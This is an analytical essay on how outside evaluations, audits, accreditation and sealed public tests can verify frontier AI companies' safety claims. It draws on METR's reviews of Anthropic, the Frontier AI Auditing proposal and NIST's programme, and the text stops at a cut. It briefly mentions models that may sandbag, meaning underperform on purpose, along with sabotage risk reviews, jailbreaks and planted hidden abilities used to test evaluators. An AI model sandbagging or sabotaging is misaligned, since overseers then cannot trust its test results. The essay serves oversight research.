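Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, doubts that members of the AI Evaluator Forum are independent enough for third-party evaluation. His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), described how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He borrowed a test from METR's own policy of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1.

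He was not persuaded. On 3 December Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, set out several gaps in the standard:

- **Jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. It therefore misses people who have recently left the company, consulted for it or received a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
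- **Competitors.** The developer under test may not control the evaluator, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a rival to do so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
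- **Family and donors.** In his invented example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group, which his father's charity funds. The father has also invested in the AI company. Bak-Coleman argues that no question in the checklist would catch these ties.
- **Future access.** An evaluator who wants the company to invite it back has a reason to be kind.

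Neither the forum nor its members appear to have published a reply to the second post, which is only days old. They could fix the first three problems by adding a few questions and banning control by competitors. But stricter rules might leave few people to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. One compromise is the approach of two American heart associations, which let experts with a relevant financial tie join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

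Some evaluators already disclose more than the checklist asks for. While METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No", as the wording allowed. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which Bak-Coleman cites, so readers could take the conflict into account, although the evaluator still worked on the assessment.

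More disclosure would not end evaluators' dependence on companies for future access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have given it model access and free usage. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that such benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty would change this. Evaluators still publish results that companies would rather not see. For example, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. But readers can't know which findings an evaluator softened or which tests it never proposed.

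*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes a more fundamental objection, that outside evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. On this view, a company should have to show that its model is safe, rather than leaving outsiders to show that it is dangerous. Short tests make this worse, because a company can cite an evaluator's failure to find anything in four days as evidence of safety.

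### What companies do with the findings

Even a well-run outside evaluation may change little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports on leading models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. The researchers classified 211 of the 1,120 findings in these reports as adverse results that could indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

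Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154, or 86%. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, would look the same as one that ignored it. Even when a company announces a fix, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, the evaluator that found the flaw may be unable to confirm the fix.

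The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures that require companies to respond to findings, fix the problems and let someone check the fixes. Evaluators can publish their findings, but they usually can't make companies respond.

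## The case for audit

SecureBio could see how GPT-5.6 Sol answered its questions, but it had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the version it tested was the one due for release. An auditor would ask for OpenAI's internal records and check the company's claims against those records and a stated standard. The auditor may rerun some tests, but most of the work is reading run logs and internal reports and interviewing staff. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the company's statements are accurate.

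*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Accountants use the word "audit" more narrowly. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), an accountant auditing a business checks whether its statements and records are accurate, while an accountant providing "assurance" also examines the processes that produced the records, such as quality controls. The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose covers both. The difference matters for AI scores because a log can record a run correctly even if staff repeated the run until they liked the result.

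### Auditing one score

Take the earlier example of the developer that published the best of five scores, 64%, when a retest would average 60%. Chance alone often produces a four-point gap between two tests of 200 questions, so an outsider who ran the retest couldn't show that the developer had done anything wrong. An auditor could get further:

1. The auditor writes down the claim and the rule that applies to it. Here the rule might be the developer's own promise to report every variant it tests.
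2. The developer hands over a list of all its runs of the test. The auditor looks for missing runs by comparing the list with a record that exists for another purpose, such as the log of computing time.
3. The auditor regrades a sample of answers and recalculates the score.
4. The auditor checks that the tested version is the one customers use.
5. Staff explain who chose the variant and whether they had already seen the scores.
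6. The auditor gives an opinion. In this case, the model did score 64%, but the developer broke its promise by leaving out four lower scores.

If the developer had made no such promise, the auditor could describe the selection but not call it a breach. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits are of little use without meaningful standards to check companies against. A release calendar or a methodology template could serve as such a standard for published scores.

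### Why more disclosure might not be enough

Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more, but argue that publication alone can't give outsiders well-founded trust. Companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details private, and most readers couldn't interpret them. Public documents also rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's assessment of itself, which has worked badly in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of too much self-certification.

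They expect the problem to get worse because companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, where the public can't test them, and more capable models may be more likely to sandbag.

Advocates of auditing want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company's main chatbot may have good safeguards while its staff use a riskier internal model. The company may also switch on a new tool after the audit, so that the auditor's conclusion no longer applies. Or it may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

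Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. How much better that is depends on how much the auditor saw.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
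|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with and without safeguards; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and of safety decisions, and staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
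| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything relevant, including full access to all models and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

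In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) audits, which it considered already feasible, as the minimum for the most advanced AI in general. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and expected it to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The paper estimated that they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively, but only with significant investment soon.

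AAL-2 matters most for published scores. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations to verify that the company ran them as described, and uses statistical signatures to check that the tested model is the one customers get.

Samples can miss misreported results, though. Suppose a developer ran 100 internal evaluations and misreported five. An auditor who reran ten at random would have a 58% chance of missing all five, and would need to rerun 45 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Auditors can improve their odds by concentrating on the results that mattered most to the decision to release the model. But if the developer left an evaluation off the list, the auditor could find it only through other records or staff.

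### Early reviews of Anthropic's reports

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge the argument with the redacted passages included.

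A later review shows that such a reviewer can disagree with the company. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

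### METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed

The closest thing so far to an audit beyond AAL-1 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what they had access to:

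- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models
- figures on training compute, headcount and the code that staff produce
- internal surveys, analyses and documents
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics

Anthropic declined a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met with METR often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR described them as probably the best-informed people at the company on the subject.

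METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

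METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this figure is very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering the informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

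METR also explained why it might be wrong. The index focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR was mostly answering its own question about the speed of progress rather than checking Anthropic's answer, so this is not quite an audit. It did check Anthropic's answer in a separate review of the company's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

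In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it did not have to, but his favourable reading depended on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could check this because it had the public report, a private version and other internal data. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

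Readers can't work out the size of the understatement by comparing METR's "about twice" with Anthropic's "not yet twice". METR's figure is for October and compares the current pace with an earlier one. Anthropic's is from August and compares research with and without AI. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, meaning limits that might stop progress from accelerating further. The public version includes METR's conclusion that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but not the reasoning behind it.

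Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason is plausible, since anyone doing AI research could use an explanation of what speeds it up. But both reasons justify removing the same passages, so readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or just Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

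METR's agreement with Anthropic did let it disclose that the report had redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, shows that METR used this right to include a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the findings, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. It also conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR also disclosed the limits on its access and one evaluator's talks with Anthropic about a job.

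Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Companies would also give the unredacted report to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report, which would let someone outside the company check the report's reasoning without making it public.

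The terms for METR's newer work at Anthropic are somewhat better. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model designs. Anthropic can't veto the findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

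Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has promised to consider giving it more freedom afterwards.

### What a member of the public can check

Readers of METR's public report can confirm that its headline figures are consistent with each other, because a year of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate is about two years' worth. They can also compare METR's estimate with the 1.7 times that Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models made its estimate higher. The two estimates are compatible, since 1.7 falls well inside METR's confidence interval, but both rely on Anthropic's data.

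Outsiders can also run benchmarks on the models that Anthropic has released, but this won't settle the question. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of the unreleased models rule that out.

Some of those scores may become checkable if Anthropic releases the models, because anyone with access could then test whether they perform as well as METR's trend implies. But METR's report identifies the models only by codenames such as "Model 3", and Anthropic may change a model before release, so matching a product to a point on the chart could be difficult.

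Readers have no way to check the rest:

- whether Anthropic gave METR accurate scores for every relevant model
- whether AI really accounts for about 80% of the acceleration
- whether the evidence on bottlenecks supports METR's conclusion
- how far the August report understated the acceleration
- whether Anthropic redacted more than it needed to

METR itself could probably check some of these only in part, because Anthropic's staff collected data for it. If the staff had left out a model by mistake, METR might not have noticed.

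METR's willingness to contradict the August report is a reason to trust METR, but not a conclusive one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic clearly wanted to suppress would be a stronger test of METR's independence.

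### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial auditors have long had access to confidential records and professional rules for handling them, but they have still missed or ignored enormous frauds. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Brundage and colleagues give the German payments company Wirecard as another example of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

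AI auditors would have even fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. An auditor that lost one of them might lose a large share of its income. A company could also shop around for a lenient auditor.

METR is funded by donations, so it avoids the simplest version of this problem. But Anthropic still invited METR, and the companies control which evaluators get access and on what terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports.

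Koivula and Tlaie propose that the companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the leading ones would each have paid about $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. By the estimates of Brundage and colleagues, even the lower figure would pay for several AAL-2 audits or more than a year of AAL-3. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor and provide a protected way to report interference. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period.

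The fund would break the direct financial tie and stop companies from picking friendly auditors. But the companies would still supply the money, and they might cut their contributions after a run of bad reports unless a contract or law stopped them. The fund also wouldn't determine how much the auditor could see. If such a fund had sent METR to Anthropic, Anthropic could still have redacted most of the evidence.

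Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor would have to start again and might depend more on the company's explanations while learning how everything worked. METR had plenty of help, but its view of the bottlenecks still changed several times over 11 weeks as it received more detailed information. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor at AAL-3 to stay for several years, so they rely on other safeguards, including payment from someone other than the audited company and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

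At lower assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues would let the company pay its auditor, with conditions. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between audit and industry jobs, and at AAL-2 they could not depend on a single client for most of their income. The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. It could bar negligent firms from auditing, but this would work only if companies cared whether their auditor was in good standing.

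## The case for accreditation and public test facilities

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to decide for themselves how far to trust METR. They can study its funding, disclosures and record, but they would have to do the same for SecureBio, Apollo Research and whoever tests the next model. Few people have the time, and fewer could tell a well-run biology evaluation from a poor one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a study of people who check AI systems professionally, describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

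Customers in other industries don't have to vet testers themselves. An authority accredits the laboratories that test tap water, for example, by examining them and listing the ones it considers competent. An authority can also keep the test itself and run it on every product, so that customers don't have to choose between testers. AI got small versions of both in 2026, when Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testers in May and a US government agency opened a test facility in July.

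### How laboratory accreditation works

The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product or service meets the requirements its supplier claims it meets. The supplier can do this itself or ask an outsider. Accreditors check the people who carry out these assessments.

The international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), use it to assess laboratories that test things like water, concrete and toys. Five of its features matter for AI:

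1. **Scope.** A laboratory gets accreditation for particular tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water by a named method. Accreditation for lead tells customers nothing about its tests for bacteria.
2. **Competence.** Assessors examine the staff's training, the equipment, the evidence that the method works and any pressures on the laboratory's impartiality. They also watch staff carry out tests.
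3. **Traceability.** The laboratory calibrates its instruments against references that someone else has calibrated against better ones, in an unbroken chain that usually ends at an international unit such as the kilogram.
4. **Uncertainty.** The laboratory works out how far its result could be from the true value. A reading of 9.8 micrograms per litre against a legal limit of 10 means little without this.
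5. **Proficiency tests.** An organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the answer.

Organisers often score proficiency tests with the formula z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. Scores between −2 and 2 usually count as satisfactory. Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.8. A laboratory that reports 10.9 has a satisfactory z-score of 1.1. One that reports 13 has a z-score of 3.8 and has to find out what went wrong.

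A laboratory with trained staff and tidy records could still keep getting the wrong answer, so proficiency tests check its results against known values. The IMF had no equivalent for Argentina's price index, because there was no economy with a known inflation rate on which to test the statistics agency.

### What a known sample would be for an AI model

A proficiency test needs a stable sample that every tester can obtain and whose true value the organiser knows. A model that a company serves from its own computers meets none of these conditions reliably, since the company can change it or refuse access. But substitutes can work for parts of an evaluation. UK AISI distinguishes between generating a model's outputs and analysing them, and an organiser could check how testers do each separately.

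Grading is the easiest part to check, because it doesn't require running the model being tested. The organiser could send every tester the same few hundred saved answers, whose grades a panel of experts had already agreed on. Comparing the testers' grades with the experts' would reveal any automated grader that was too lenient.

To check how testers run a benchmark, the organiser could use an open model, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can alter afterwards. Suppose the organiser has run such a model on GPQA Diamond hundreds of times, with fixed settings, and found an average score of 76%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the standard error of a single run is at most about 3 points. A tester that reported 66% would be more than three standard errors low and would fail, perhaps because it had counted error messages from its hosting company as wrong answers. A tester that reported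 71% would pass, even if a real fault had lowered its score by five points. If each tester had to average ten runs, the standard error would fall below 1 point, and a five-point shortfall would be obvious.

Elicitation is harder to test. An organiser could train a model to have an ability that it shows only under certain conditions, then see which testers find it and how long they take. Because the organiser would know the ability was there, the results would give some evidence of how much a given team would probably miss, which readers of SecureBio's four-day test of Astra can't tell. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that emerges in ordinary training, though, and the organiser would need a new model for each round because testers talk to each other.

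AI evaluation also has no reference standard like the kilogram. A tester can trace a score to an exact set of questions, a grader version and a configuration, but this doesn't show that the questions measure "deception" or "expertise in biology". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It adds that benchmarks and audits often fail to accurately capture abstract concepts such as deception or power-seeking.

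### Singapore's scheme for AI testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, plans to accredit firms that sell testing of generative AI applications. Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) calls this the first such accreditation scheme in Asia and gives a launch date of the third quarter of 2026.

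The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a scheme in which assessors will compare a firm's testing services with official guidelines, such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They will also consider the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. The last criterion is unrelated to competence, which suggests that the scheme is partly meant to build up a local industry. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

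The scheme resembles ISO/IEC 17025 in accrediting each firm for a documented scope. But its published criteria do not mention proficiency tests, so a firm could presumably qualify without showing that its results agree with anyone else's. The foundation is still refining the criteria with industry.

Singapore's scheme also covers only firms that test products built on AI models, such as a bank's chatbot. It does not cover organisations like SecureBio that test the models themselves before launch, so it would leave out most of the scores in launch posts and system cards.

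### The clearinghouse proposal

Accreditation would not stop a company from picking the most lenient tester on the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published on 28 September, proposes a US federal body to deal with both problems. The body would have three main functions:

- It would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee them afterwards.
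- It would assign an accredited auditor to each audit, so that the company could not choose.
- It would channel fees from companies that opt in to the auditors, partly to help new firms enter the market.

The plan resembles the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, but adds formal accreditation. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues that evaluators need "a viable business model", which the fees would also help provide.

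The federation's memo favors private auditors under government supervision over an agency that does the testing. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would be a tempting target for the same influence, because it would decide who may audit and who audits whom.

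US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the regulator buys some cars to check them. The memo's claim that nowhere would consumers simply rely on carmakers' own safety assessments is also a little off. The US example supports public testing at least as well as it supports accredited auditors.

An accreditation body would have power mainly over auditors. Companies would join voluntarily, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out. An assigned auditor could also face the limits on access and publication that METR faced at Anthropic.

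The idea of a go-between is older than the current interest in embedded evaluators. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed an international body to coordinate risk evaluations, partly because evaluators were duplicating some work and neglecting some risks. Developers would have been members alongside the evaluators, whereas in the newer plan developers pay but do not choose the evaluators.

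### How the EU plans to score evaluators

The EU already has a practical reason to judge evaluators. Its Code of Practice involves outside evaluators in assessing the riskiest general-purpose models, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has to decide whether companies comply. To do that, it needs a way to distinguish rigorous evaluations from lenient ones.

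On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or hacking, be able to test a model for systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

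Participants were mostly positive but asked for clarifications, and they suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The workshop did not settle the matter, and the AI Office has warned that its views may change as the field develops.

With a score instead of a pass or fail, an evaluator with deep expertise and a modest conflict of interest would not have to be simply accepted or rejected. But someone has to decide how much expertise makes up for how much conflict. The AI Office took its advice largely from people with a stake in the answer. It chose participants for their experience evaluating such models or their standing in AI governance, so some of them could later be scored under the system they helped shape. That was probably unavoidable, given how few people understand this work.

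According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), these requirements apply to evaluators that companies engage, not to the independent experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission selects those experts.

### NIST's sealed tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its own test instead. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) has two kinds of volunteer. Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data, scores them all the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty.

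NIST calls the data "sequestered". Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, or tune its prompts to them. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests:

| Task | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error: the average squared gap between the model's numbers and the correct ones |
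| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost that combines missed events and false alarms |

Chance has little effect on the largest of these. If a model made errors in 10% of 10,000 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would be 10% plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points.

So far the programme is a demonstration. It launched with results from one open-source model from autumn 2025, which the website lists as "Example Model 1". The road map has four phases of growth but no dates, and NIST will test models first come, first served, as capacity allows. The three tasks are also very different from the hacking, biology and coding tests that companies report in their system cards.

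### Which claims a sealed test settles

NIST's approach helps most with verifying the computation, one of the five claims behind a published result. NIST runs the procedure itself, so readers no longer depend on the developer for the arithmetic, the grading or the number of runs. They depend instead on NIST, which isn't selling the model.

Testing by NIST partly addresses incomplete reporting. NIST posts the results for every submitted system along with the name of the organisation that submitted it, so a developer that entered five variants would have all five scores published. The developer could instead test the variants privately on its own questions and enter only the winner, but this would be harmless because NIST's sealed questions would serve as a retest. However, a developer that expects a poor score can simply not enter, and NIST has no control over the other benchmarks in the developer's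 launch post.

NIST decides when to publish results, so developers cannot control the timing. It has committed only to updating its leaderboard periodically and its summary reports at least once a year. A release calendar would be easy to add, since government agencies already know how to keep one.

Verifying a model's identity is harder. The leaderboard names each model, but the submitted version may not be the one customers use. A facility could check by running the sealed test on the public product, but if the model is closed, the questions would pass through the developer's computers, where staff could copy them. The facility would have to give up some secrecy or use a separate set of questions that don't need to stay secret.

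Hidden questions rule out one threat to validity, that the model has seen the answers, but they can't show that the task measures anything broader. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and state that NIST does not endorse any product.

### Immature methods, few testers and misleading badges

Critics of accreditation doubt that knowledge about AI evaluation is settled enough to accredit. Anka Reuel told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more when tests involve groups of agents instead of single models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. An official standard could lock in today's weak methods and make them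 look authoritative. The accreditation body UKAS (2026) met a version of this problem in guidance on a different question, how accredited bodies may use AI in their own work. It concluded that a uniform set of requirements drawn from standards such as ISO/IEC 17025 was neither feasible nor appropriate.

Supporters can answer that ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory choose its own tests, provided it shows that its method works for a scope as narrow as necessary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a list of approved methods that can change as the technology does. An accreditor could start with the running and grading of standard benchmarks, where a known sample is feasible, and leave out tests for sabotage or deception for now. This seems sensible, but it would accredit the scores that are already easiest to verify and not the safety tests that people most need help judging.

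The shortage of testers is a more practical problem. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks, though they did not claim the list was complete. A few dozen exist now, but an accreditor might still have to choose between strict independence rules that hardly any of them could meet and loose rules that would let it accredit testers with the conflicts of interest Bak-Coleman criticizes.

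Accreditation could protect the evaluators that companies already favour from new competitors. Singapore's scheme and the proposal by Koivula and Tlaie both look for a track record, and an evaluator of unreleased models can get one only if a developer gives it access. Proficiency tests would help, because a new team could prove its skill on an open model or a set of saved answers without a developer's invitation.

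People may also mistake accreditation of the tester for proof that the product is safe. The AI Verify Foundation warns that its accreditation doesn't guarantee safety or cover changes made after a test. Certificates for companies can be misread too. UKAS has accredited BSI, the British standards body, to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, but a customer might easily take such a certificate as a judgement of the company's models.

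*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), which Bogen co-wrote, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required employers to get audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change their behaviour much.

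*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, whatever legal status the verifying bodies have, each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and the record should list what the evaluators left out. A finding about a model that drafts emails would not carry over to the same model when it screens job applicants, and a new version would need a new review.

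Even when a record states such limits, it is hard to ensure that they appear wherever the accreditation is advertised. An accreditation body can tell a laboratory how to use its logo and can withdraw accreditation if the laboratory misleads people. It has no such power over an AI developer, which could write "tested by an accredited evaluator" in a launch post and mention the scope only in a footnote.

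## What each approach can verify

Disclosure rules, outside testing, audit and accreditation check different things. To compare them, suppose a developer tests a new model on 300 biology questions and it answers 216 (72%) correctly. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 75%, its "concern threshold", so it releases this one without them.

### What a score of 72% rules out

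The standard error of the score is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 300), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 77%, which includes the threshold. A model that would answer 75% of all such questions correctly would score 72% or less on about one in eight random sets of 300.

Whether a score of 72% on 300 questions misses a 75% threshold depends on how the developer worded its promise. If the promise covers the score on these questions, the model is below the threshold. But the developer presumably cares about the broader knowledge that the questions sample, and the result is inconclusive about that. At a score of 72%, the test would have needed about 860 questions for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall below 75%. Running the same 300 questions again would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in which questions the test contains.

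The published number could also hide a fault. Here are two possibilities:

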